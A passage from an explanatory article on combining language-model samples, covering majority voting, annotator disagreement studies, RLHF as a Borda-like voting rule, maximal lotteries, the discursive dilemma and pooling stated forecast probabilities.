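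Training can push a model towards the majority in this way. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) analysed standard methods of training on human preferences. In their model, training raises each response's share of support to a power, typically between 10 and 100, and multiplies the result by the response's original probability. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses, raising the shares to the tenth power turns odds of four to one into about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues point out that favouring the majority, like taking a majority vote, can help if the disagreement is only random error.

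Real models lose less variety than this formula implies, but they do lose some. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with survey results before and after such training, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions match. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma.

A program could also count one vote per group instead of one per sample. The result would then depend on how the groups are defined, a problem Wu and Bodhwani warn about for equal weights in general. If each of the city's three groups had one accurate spokesperson, A, B and C would tie. If the program split B's supporters into shopkeepers and disabled residents, B would win with two votes out of four, although only 30% of the city wants it.

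### When a description fits people who disagree

Prompts often describe a person by age, occupation or home town instead of stating a preference. Suppose the app's only information about a user is that they are over 65, and 60% of people over 65 prefer A to C while 40% prefer C. A is then the best guess for any one of them, just as 1612 was for the painter's birth date.

But a 101-sample vote would recommend A to about 98% of users over 65, which turns a modest majority into a stereotype. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can oversimplify complex views even without a vote, and Wu and Bodhwani add that a demographic label may trigger an exaggerated association. If the label led the model to answer A 75% of the time, even a 15-sample vote would return A 98% of the time.

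A more detailed description may not solve the problem. Each persona in the survey simulation by Jang and colleagues has six attributes, and even these fit many people who disagree with each other.

Voting also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose people under 30 favour C over A by 60% to 40%, and older people favour A over C by the same margin. The true gap in support for A is 20 percentage points, but votes over 101 samples widen it to 96. Voting can also hide a gap. If A has 60% support in one group and 90% in another, the groups look almost identical because A wins nearly every vote in both.

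Checking the overall result won't necessarily reveal such errors. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one supporting an option by 80% to 20% and the other opposing it by the same margin. A model that reverses the two groups still predicts the correct 50–50 split overall. A five-sample vote within each group would then return the wrong side 94% of the time, but the overall split would still be 50–50.

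Some disagreement comes from mistakes, such as misreading a question or pressing the wrong button. But *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that when several people rate the same response, their ratings often form separate clusters or opposite poles rather than varying slightly around a mean.

Models tend to disagree about the same texts that people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders, who sort texts into categories. In the studies with more reliable coding, the models' average agreement with a human coder was 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that the other coders disagreed about. The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people. Repeated samples from one model may vary less than answers from different models.

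### A separate vote for each annotator

Researchers can test how well a model predicts individual people by using texts that several people have labelled. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition with four such data sets:

- about 7,000 replies in imagined conversations, which people rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6
- 18,778 online replies in nine languages, which people marked as ironic or not
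- 500 pairs of questions, rated from −5 to 5 for how closely they paraphrase each other
- 500 pairs of statements, for which people judged whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

The competition had two tasks. In one, a program predicted the label each annotator (a person who labels data) would give an item. In the other, it predicted the distribution of labels for each item.

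In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of combining ten samples from Qwen3-32B. For the first task, the prompt described the annotators by details such as age and gender, and each sample listed one predicted label per person. They then took a majority vote for each annotator. Each vote therefore combined predictions of one person's preferences, although the description said little about what that person thought.

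The table shows each method's error, so lower is better. For sarcasm and paraphrase, the error is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's, divided by the range of the scale. For irony and inference, it is the fraction of predicted labels that were wrong.

| Data set | One sample | Vote per annotator | Best-of-N | Annotator's most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
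| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Irony | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Inference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Voting reduced the error on three data sets and left it about the same on the fourth. But it didn't make up for the model's poor knowledge of the annotators. On sarcasm and irony, a program that ignored the text and always predicted each annotator's most common label did better than the vote. In the official results on new items, voting had an error of 0.414 on irony, compared with 0.316 for that program.

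The best entries in the competition learned from each annotator's earlier labels. The winner's error on sarcasm was 0.156, compared with 0.231 for voting. The winner also used a different model with extra training, so comparing these figures doesn't show how much the earlier labels helped. However, Leonardelli and colleagues report that the winning team tested the effect of those labels separately and found large gains on all four data sets. Adding demographic details made almost no difference.

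Ruiz and colleagues never pooled different annotators' labels in one vote, so their results support voting separately for each person but don't show what happens when a program votes across people.

Taking a separate vote for each annotator can still remove disagreement if the model can't distinguish between the annotators. Suppose two out of five annotators find a reply ironic, and the model gives each of the five a 40% chance of finding it ironic. One sample per annotator predicts 52% of their labels correctly on average. A ten-sample vote with random tie-breaks predicts 55% correctly, but it marks the reply as ironic for only 27% of annotators on average. A vote over a very large number of samples gets 60% correct, but it predicts that nobody finds the reply ironic. The error rate falls as the number of samples grows, so someone who checked only the error rate wouldn't notice that the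 disagreement had disappeared.

For the second task, the model wrote a full distribution of labels in each sample, and the program averaged the ten distributions. This table shows the distance from the human distribution, and lower numbers are again better. The rows use different distance measures, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Data set | One sample | Average of ten | Best-of-N | Data set's overall average |
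|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| Paraphrase | 1.96 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 2.89 |
| Irony | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Inference | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Averaging reduced the distance by 8% or 9% on every data set. Some of this success was guaranteed. If $h$ is the human distribution and $p_1, \dots, p_N$ are the predictions, then for distances of the kind used here,

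$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n - h \right\rVert \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert p_n - h \rVert$$

The averaged prediction is at least as close to the human distribution as the individual predictions are on average, and it is closer when their errors partly cancel. If people split 50–50 and two samples predict 80–20 and 20–80, the average is exactly right, but if both samples predict 80–20, averaging changes nothing. The experiment shows how much the errors cancelled in practice.

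Averaging also keeps the spread that a vote would lose. Ruiz and colleagues found that averaging flattened the predicted distribution when the ten samples disagreed and left it nearly unchanged when they agreed. Mixing every prediction with a uniform distribution also flattened the predictions but didn't make them more accurate.

Best-of-N, the third method, used a second language model to grade each step of the written reasoning, then kept the prediction from the sample with the highest average grade. This made little difference on most data sets, and with one of the two grading models it made the irony predictions worse. On mathematics problems, the same code raised the rate of correct answers by 14% on one set and 18% on another. Ruiz and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and logic left the model reasoning vaguely about human disagreement, which makes its reasoning steps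 hard to grade.

They also calculated what a perfect judge could achieve by picking the best of the ten predictions. On irony, the error for individual annotators would have dropped from 0.43 to 0.18. This overstates how much a real judge could improve the predictions, because the best of ten can have a low error by chance. If five annotators give yes-or-no labels and a program guesses all five by tossing coins, the best of ten such lists has an average error of only 0.17, but a judge could identify that list only by already knowing the annotators' labels.

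### Training on answers that a program can check

Many recent reasoning models learn from mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards responses that people prefer. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models built from the same base model, one trained with RLVR and the other with RLHF.

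Ni and colleagues asked models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters to predict what share of annotators would choose a label. The five data sets covered hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot responses. They tested the models on 1,000 random items per data set and on 200 items where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority.

On the contested items, RLVR models came closer to the human split than RLHF models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. On random items, RLVR models came closer in 62% of comparisons but were no better at identifying which items would divide people.

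Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. On contested items, asking RLHF models to reason before answering improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF models that reasoned did better on average than RLVR models on all five data sets. RLHF models that answered immediately did worse than RLVR models on four of the five. Forcing RLVR models to reason for longer rarely helped.

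Ni and colleagues read the reasoning for 40 items on which an RLVR model and an RLHF model disagreed. In 85% of them, the RLVR model focused on the labelling instructions and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model considered how people's backgrounds might differ. This fits the idea that training on problems with one correct answer teaches a model to look for one, but the researchers didn't test that explanation directly.

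Ni and colleagues also asked each model ten times for the most likely human label, as an alternative to asking it for a share. They used the frequencies of its answers as the predicted distribution and took a majority vote, treating the label with more than half of the answers as the predicted majority. This vote usually predicted the majority's label better than the stated shares did, and it was more accurate with RLVR models than with RLHF models. The stated shares were closer to the human distribution than the answer frequencies were in 92.5% of comparisons on random items and 98.3% on contested ones.

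The poor result for frequencies is partly due to the prompt. If people split 60–40, a perfect model that is asked for the most likely label should give the majority's label all ten times. The frequencies then measure the model's uncertainty about which side is larger, rather than the size of each side. Prompting the model to answer as a different annotator in each sample might have worked better, but this study didn't try that.

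An earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 found the opposite ranking. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, compared ten sampled labels with a distribution that the model stated directly, using three sets of possibly offensive texts. On posts about Brexit, the total variation distance from the human labels was about 0.13 for sampling and 0.36 for direct statements. Most of the improvement came from texts on which all the annotators agreed, where repeated samples that agree with one another are accurate. Such texts made up 69% of the full Brexit data set. On the most divided of the three sets, sampling was still better, and a high temperature reduced the distance from 0.26 to 0.22.

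In a later study, *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) gave seven open reasoning models three sets of language questions that 100 people had each answered. They measured each model's answer probabilities before and after it reasoned. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the distribution of human answers in 19 of 21 combinations of model and question set. The study didn't compare the two kinds of training, so it doesn't replicate the finding about RLVR.

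Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning that another model had written. On one question set, differences in the reasoning text accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy but only about 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. Most of the variation in distance depended on which model read the text. The reasoning therefore largely determined the top answer, while the model's earlier training had more influence on how it divided the remaining probability, which a vote would discard.

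Human labels still help predict disagreement. Ni and colleagues trained two small models on thousands of items with several labels each. The better one came closer to the human split than any of the large models on four of the five contested sets, the exception being hate speech. Such training needs the full set of labels for each item. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) found that training on the full set instead of the majority label reduced divergence from human judgments by 32% on average.

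## What voting theory says about majorities and lotteries

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision. In its terms, a vote over a model's samples is plurality rule, which counts only each voter's first choice. Voters' lower rankings, which it ignores, can show that most of them prefer another option to the winner.

### First choices and pairwise majorities

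Suppose a second city is considering the same three plans for car-free streets: a broad expansion (A), an expansion with exemptions (B) and no change (C). Its residents rank them in three ways:

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | C | B | A |
| 25% | B | C | A |

Suppose also that a model represents these residents accurately, so that each sample gives the first choice of a random resident. A has the largest share, so a large enough vote returns A. Because C is close behind, A wins a 101-sample vote only about 70% of the time, but it wins a 1,001-sample vote about 97% of the time.

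Yet 60% of residents prefer B to A, and 65% prefer B to C. An option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who also proved the jury theorem. B is the Condorcet winner even though it has the fewest first choices. A would also lose to C, by 60% to 40%, so the plurality winner loses to both other plans.

A program could find B by having the model rank every option in each sample instead of giving a single answer. With 101 accurate rankings, B would beat both other options about 98% of the time.

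Some groups have no Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives Condorcet's own example, in which a third of a group ranks three options X, Y, Z, another third ranks them Y, Z, X, and the last third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. This is a majority cycle, and it occurs even though every member has a consistent ranking. Whichever option the group picks, two-thirds of its members prefer a specific alternative.

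### Drawing one ballot at random

Under plurality rule, voters can also gain by misstating their preferences. The 25% of residents whose favourite is B can see that B will come last. If they vote for C instead, C wins with 60%, and they get their second choice rather than their third.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, looked for rules under which nobody can gain by doing this. One of them, which economists call random dictatorship, draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome, so voters do best by putting their real favourite first. In the second city, this rule chooses A with a probability of 40%, B with 25% and C with 35%.

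Another of Gibbard's examples, which also rewards honesty, is to draw two options from the hat and hold a majority vote between them. The second city would then adopt B two times in three and C one time in three, because B beats both other plans and C beats A. Unlike random dictatorship, this method can choose a plan that everyone likes less than another. If everyone ranks the same plan first and the same plan second, the hat may still produce the second and third plans, and the city then adopts the second.

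Gibbard proved that this flaw is hard to avoid. Suppose there are at least three options and voters rank them without ties. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting, and the rule never adopts an option that everyone ranks below some other option, then the rule must pick one voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and adopt that voter's top choice. Random dictatorship is the version that gives every voter the same chance. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's work also implies that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting under any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

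A single sample from a model that reproduces first choices is in effect a random ballot, and a vote over many samples is a plurality election. The argument about honesty applies to the people whose preferences a developer collects, not to the samples, which have no interests to advance by misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that contributors who understand how a developer combines their judgments can influence the result through the labels they give and the comparisons they choose to make.

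Gibbard did not recommend random dictatorship. He called his paper's examples "unattractive", and mixtures of this kind "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". One reason is that a lottery can fail to select a good compromise. Suppose every resident of the second city values a first choice at 1, a second choice at 0.8 and a third choice at 0. A random ballot is then worth 0.60 on average to A's supporters, 0.55 to C's and 0.53 to B's. Adopting B for certain is worth 0.8 to A's and C's supporters and 1 to B's, so all three groups would be better off with B than with the lottery.

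### Maximal lotteries

A different rule uses chance only when there is no Condorcet winner. For any two options $x$ and $y$, let the margin $M(x,y)$ be the percentage of voters who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the percentage who prefer $y$ to $x$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p_x$ that satisfies

$$\sum_x p_x\, M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every option } y$$

In other words, if we draw one option from the lottery and ask a random voter to compare it with any fixed rival, the voter is at least as likely to prefer the drawn option as to prefer the rival. Brandl and Brandt note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) that at least one such lottery always exists, and exactly one when the number of voters is odd.

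In the second city, A's margin against B is −20 and C's is −30. With B as the rival, the condition is $-20p_A - 30p_C \ge 0$, which holds only if A and C both have probability zero, so the maximal lottery always chooses B.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, very large vote | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 0% | 67% | 33% |
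| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In Condorcet's example of a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third. The probabilities are unequal when the groups of voters differ in size. Suppose 40% of voters rank three options X, Y, Z, 35% rank them Y, Z, X and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 30 points, Y beats Z by 50 and Z beats X by 20. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so X gets 50%, Y 20% and Z 30%. These probabilities differ from the shares of first choices, since Y has a lower probability than Z even though more voters rank it first.

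The maximal lottery also solves a game much like matching pennies. Two players each secretly name an option, and the player whose option has less support pays the other the margin between the options. An opponent can't exploit a player who chooses options with the maximal lottery's probabilities.

A majority vote would undo this mix. If a model answered X, Y or Z with these probabilities, a vote over 101 samples would return X about 99% of the time, even though 60% of the voters prefer Z to X.

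Whether a random voting rule protects minorities depends on how it sets the probabilities. A maximal lottery often gives a minority's preferred option no chance of winning. If 51% of people rank an option first, that option beats every rival by at least 51 to 49, so it is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery chooses it with a probability of one. In the town where 60% want a library and 40% want a swimming pool, a maximal lottery always chooses the library, as does an unlimited majority vote. Random dictatorship would choose the pool 40% of the time.

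The case for maximal lotteries rests on a proof by Brandl and Brandt that, under some technical conditions, this is the only rule with two consistency properties. First, if two electorates would each choose the same lottery, the combined electorate chooses it too. Second, if every voter ranks several similar options next to one another, those options together receive the probability that one of them would have received alone, and they split it as they would if they were the only options. Random dictatorship has only the first property.

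Similar options can change the winner of a vote over samples, as in the example where a model recommended surgery 40% of the time and two drugs 35% and 25%. Suppose the samples were full rankings, and those that put one drug first put the other second. Each drug would then beat surgery by 60% to 40%, and a maximal lottery would never choose surgery, however many similar drugs the list contained. Brandl and Brandt also prove that a rule that only names a winner, or a set of tied winners, can't be both unaffected by such near-copies and consistent when electorates merge, so a rule needs probabilities to meet both conditions.

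### Reward learning as an election

Developers combine people's preferences before a model produces any samples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score each response, and the language model learns to produce responses with high scores. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people prefer response $i$ to response $k$ with probability $\sigma(r_i - r_k)$, where $r_i$ and $r_k$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

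This procedure amounts to a voting rule. If people compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$\sum_{k \ne i} \sigma(r_i - r_k) = \sum_{k \ne i} P(i \succ k)$$

where $P(i \succ k)$ is the share of comparisons in which people chose $i$ over $k$. The left side is larger for a response with a higher score, so the reward model ranks responses by their average success against all the others. This gives the same ranking as the Borda count, an election method in which a voter's last choice gets no points, the next one up gets one, and so on.

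The Borda count can overrule a majority. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give the example of five people choosing among three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets seven points, blue six and green two, so red wins although three of the five put blue first.

The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 artificial comparisons drawn from these preferences. With standard RLHF, the model answered "red" almost every time. They trained another copy with a method that approximates a maximal lottery by rewarding a response when people prefer it to the model's other responses. That copy answered "blue" almost every time. When they removed green, which nobody ranked first, the model's answer switched from red to blue under standard RLHF but stayed blue under the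 other method.

They also tested cyclic preferences, with three equal groups ranking the colours in rotation. The maximal-lottery method produced each colour about a third of the time, whereas standard RLHF converged on green, even though the preferences favoured no colour overall.

These experiments show that the two training methods behave as the theory predicts. But they used one prompt, three answers and invented voters, so they provide little evidence of how either method would represent a real public. In the first test, red is the first or second choice of all five people and blue is the last choice of two, so blue is not clearly the fairer result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer blue because they want the model to follow the majority.

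*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) supports the theory with a proof that standard RLHF can miss a Condorcet winner. But in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that standard RLHF finds the Condorcet winner if exactly one person judges each pair of responses. They say this is the usual practice because a second judgment would double the cost. With one judgment per pair, every $P(i \succ k)$ is 0 or 1, so a response that wins all its comparisons has the highest total. The colour experiment had hundreds of judgments for each pair, so this result doesn't apply to it.

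The theorem guarantees that the reward model follows the labels, but if each pair is judged only once, the winner may not be the public's choice. If a different random resident of the second city judged each pair of plans, B would win both of its comparisons only 39% of the time (0.60 × 0.65). A would win both of its comparisons 16% of the time, and C would win both of its comparisons 21% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three judgments would form a cycle.

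For data with several judgments per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair, then training the reward model on the results. The model then ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat, so it always puts a Condorcet winner first. In the second city, B beats two plans, C beats one and A beats none. Taking a majority vote on each pair favours majorities even more plainly, because a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label.

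Xiao and colleagues recognise that if three people prefer one response and two prefer another, a model that produces only the first gives no weight to the minority's preference. They therefore suggest a different target, found by dividing people into groups with compatible preferences, working out a distribution for each group and averaging these in proportion to group size. In practice they would approximate it by the share of people who rank each response first. For the second city that is 40% for A, 25% for B and 35% for C, the same as random dictatorship. Neither standard RLHF nor training on majority labels generally reaches this target. A developer has to decide whether the model should produce what the majority prefers or reproduce the division of opinion.

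### Is voting over samples unfair to minorities?

The worry about ignoring two people out of five also applies to voting over samples. If 40% of a town wants a pool and 40% of a model's samples are "pool", a program that always returns "library" seems to deny the minority something it was due. This argument holds only if samples stand for people, the model's proportions match the people's, and fairness to a group means giving it a proportional share of the outputs.

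Samples often don't represent people. When a model gets a sum wrong in 40% of its samples, nobody loses out when the vote rejects the wrong answers. Even on a question of taste, a thousand samples all come from one distribution, and drawing more doesn't consult anyone new. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that samples only have to carry information about people, as in a simulated survey where each prompt describes a respondent. The argument then depends on how accurate that information is.

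So far, that accuracy is often poor, as the survey simulation by Jang and colleagues showed. Suppose 40% of the town wants the pool but the model outputs "pool" only 10% of the time. A single sample then gives the pool a 10% chance instead of 40%, and voting can lower that chance by only 10 more percentage points. If the model instead outputs "pool" 60% of the time, a large vote will return the minority's choice almost every time. These errors don't make voting fair, but they mean a single sample may not be fair either.

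Even when the proportions are accurate, equal treatment doesn't require proportional results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem, published by Kenneth May in 1952, which shows that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must handle any combination of votes, treat all voters equally, treat both options equally, and respond positively when voters change their minds. The pool's supporters lose even though their votes count as much as anyone else's.

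May's theorem covers only rules that return a decision or a tie, so it doesn't rule out a lottery such as a random ballot, which also gives every voter equal influence. The theorem is also a less persuasive argument for majority rule when the same people lose repeatedly. If an office uses a model to choose its background music every day and 60% of the staff want jazz, a daily majority vote will always choose jazz. Playing something else on two days out of five seems fairer, with little loss to the majority.

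Proportional output doesn't give everyone an equal chance of satisfaction either. In the office, jazz lovers would be happy on 60% of days and the others on 40%. Tossing a fair coin each day would equalise their chances but give the larger group no extra weight. Someone who says voting is unfair has to explain which kind of equality matters.

A more serious objection concerns harmful views. Suppose 5% of landlords would refuse tenants of a particular religion, and a model advises landlords in proportion to what landlords think. One reply in 20 would recommend illegal discrimination. This would hurt tenants, whose views weren't part of the distribution. A vote would remove this advice, but only because few landlords share the prejudice. If most did, the vote would return it nearly every time. A separate check that rejects harmful answers works in both cases and leaves harmless minority opinions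 alone.

Some decisions also need a single answer. The town can build only one of its two projects, and drawing lots would still leave one group with nothing. When a model decides who qualifies for a benefit, random variation would give two applicants with identical circumstances different results, which is also unfair. And a guaranteed compromise can be better for every group than a proportional lottery, as it was in the second city.

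The fairness argument is much stronger when the outputs repeatedly represent or serve a particular population, someone has checked the proportions against that population, and all of the competing answers are acceptable. The office music example meets these conditions. So does a simulated survey, although the main objection to voting there is that it misrepresents opinion.

### Votes on linked questions

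All of these rules choose one answer to one question. A model's output often contains several connected answers, as when it fills in a form with a field for each finding and another for the recommendation. If a program takes a separate majority vote on each field, the fields in the completed form may contradict each other even though every sample was consistent.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of income.

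| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts every reason for giving up the pay rise and also rejects giving it up. No employee holds that set of views.

List and Pettit wrote about groups of people, but the same arithmetic applies to a model's samples. Suppose a model gives each of the three employees' sets of answers a third of the time. No single sample contradicts itself, but a separate majority vote on each field can produce the contradictory bottom row. This becomes more likely with more samples, happening 22% of the time with three, 74% with 15 and over 99% with 101.

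The contradiction can also develop over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then votes in September on whether to cut other spending. A program that votes on each question in a separate conversation could approve the tax cut and the defence spending but reject the other cuts, with nothing to show that the answers conflict.

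They prove that replacing majority voting with another procedure doesn't solve the problem in general. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments if it accepts any consistent views from the members, treats the members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

A program can avoid contradictions by giving up one of these conditions. It could vote on whole forms, but ten yes-or-no fields allow 1,024 combinations, so samples might rarely match. It could vote only on the recommendation, as self-consistency does, and then return one complete sample that supports it. Or it could vote on the reasons and work out the recommendation from the results, which here means no pay rise.

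Whether voting on the reasons makes sense depends on why the samples differ. Suppose the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each sample then made one mistake, and voting on the reasons corrects all three and reaches a right answer that no sample gave. But if the samples represent three employees with different views, the employees lose a pay rise that they all voted to keep.

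## Stated uncertainty and hedged answers

A model can express doubt in an answer by writing that a painter was "probably" born in 1612 or that this date is 70% likely. Its samples can also disagree, with some giving 1612 and others 1614. A program that takes a majority vote and returns only the winner discards both kinds of doubt.

### Doubt within samples and between them

Suppose the painter was certainly born in one of those two years, and a program draws ten samples.

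| What the ten samples contain | Winner | Vote share | Average probability given to 1612 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answer "1612, 70% likely" | 1612 | 100% | 70% |
| Seven answer "1612, certain" and three "1614, certain" | 1612 | 70% | 70% |
| Seven answer "1612, 70% likely" and three "1614, 70% likely" | 1612 | 70% | 58% |

A majority vote returns "1612" in every row. Reporting the vote share as well shows how much the samples disagree, but not the uncertainty stated within each one. If all ten samples give 1612 with 70% confidence, the vote share is 100%, and it would still be 100% with a thousand such samples. A reader who mistook the vote share for a probability would think the date was certain.

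Averaging the stated probabilities counts both kinds of doubt but mixes them together. A standard identity separates them. If sample $i$ gives 1612 the probability $p_i$, and the average is $\bar{p}$, then

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The left side measures the total doubt and is largest when $\bar{p}$ is 50%. On the right, the first sum measures doubt within samples and the second measures disagreement between them. If ten samples each give 70%, the total is 0.21, all of it from doubt within samples. If seven samples are certain of 1612 and three are certain of 1614, the total is also 0.21, but all of it comes from disagreement between samples.

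The remedy depends on the kind of uncertainty. If every sample gives 1612 a 70% probability based on the records, only new records will help. If all ten samples express certainty, but seven give 1612 and three give something else, at least three are wrong, and comparing the samples' reasoning may show why.

The winning answer's vote share is also biased upward when there are few samples. If a model gives two dates equally often, the winner of a three-sample vote still gets at least two-thirds of the votes, and 75% on average. The average falls to 62% with ten samples and 54% with 100.

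Nor does the vote share show how the losing samples are divided. An answer with six votes out of ten might face one rival with four votes or four rivals with one vote each. Nan, He and colleagues measure the whole spread with entropy,

$$U = -\sum_a P(a) \log P(a)$$

where $P(a)$ is the fraction of samples that give the answer $a$. Entropy is zero when all the samples agree. It is 0.67 for the six-to-four split and 1.23 when the four losing votes are scattered. For answers in free text, a program first has to group the samples that mean the same thing, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes.

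The content of the disagreement between samples can be more useful than its size. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a model asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some samples named Robert Borden and noted that he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen, who took office that month. Both answers are right for part of the year, but a vote would return only one.

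The researchers gave sets of ten conflicting answers to a second model and asked whether the question was ambiguous or the first model lacked some knowledge. They then clarified the questions and sampled again. The entropy of the answers fell sharply for questions the second model had classified as ambiguous and changed little for those where it had attributed the conflict to missing knowledge.

### Combining stated probabilities

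When each sample states a probability, a program can combine the numbers instead of voting on the answers. The linear average gives the answer $a$ the probability

$$\hat{p}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(a)$$

The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them, then rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\hat{p}(a) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i(a)^{1/N}$$

For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as averaging the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and converting the result back to a probability (*Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, 2026). A program can also take the median or mode of the stated probabilities.

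Suppose five samples put the chance that a bill will pass at 60%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95%.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mode | 60% |
| Median | 70% |
| Linear average | 73% |
| Logarithmic pool | 77% |
| Majority vote on whether the bill will pass | "Yes", with a vote share of 100% |

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the linear average tends to preserve disagreement, while the logarithmic pool usually gives a sharper result and is sensitive to probabilities near zero. If four samples give a bill a 60% chance of passing and one gives it 0.1%, the linear average is 48% and the logarithmic pool is 26%. The median is still 60%, which helps if the outlier is a mistake and hurts if it is the only sample that reflects the bill's withdrawal.

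*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) counts a crashed run as a forecast of 50%. If the other four runs forecast 95%, the crash lowers the linear average by nine percentage points and the logarithmic pool by about four. Leaving out the failed run would avoid this without losing any evidence about the event.

Averaging forecasts has the same guaranteed benefit as averaging predicted label distributions. Under the Brier score, the size of the benefit is easy to calculate. Counting only the squared error for the event itself, with an outcome $o$ of 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't,

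$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o)^2 = (\bar{p}-o)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The last term is how much averaging reduces the error. For the five forecasts about the bill, it is 0.018 whether or not the bill passes. A single forecast can still do better than the average by luck.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared ways of combining sampled forecasts, using a system built on OpenAI's o3. On one set of questions about future events, single forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1182 (lower is better). Taking the mean of ten forecasts reduced it to 0.1140, and taking the median reduced it to 0.1138. When a language model picked the best of the ten instead, the score was 0.1191. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also found that the median of five sampled probabilities generally beat a single one.

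Some forecasters go further and push the combined probability away from 50%, which they call extremizing. The usual method takes the odds from the logarithmic pool and raises them to a power $d$ greater than one. If the pool gives the probability $q$, the result $\hat{p}$ satisfies

$$\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{d}$$

This makes sense when the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two analysts both start at 50%, and each then sees an independent clue that justifies 70%. Someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds, $(7/3)^2$, and get 84%, which corresponds to $d = 2$. But if both analysts saw the same clue, the right answer is still 70%, and $d$ should be 1.

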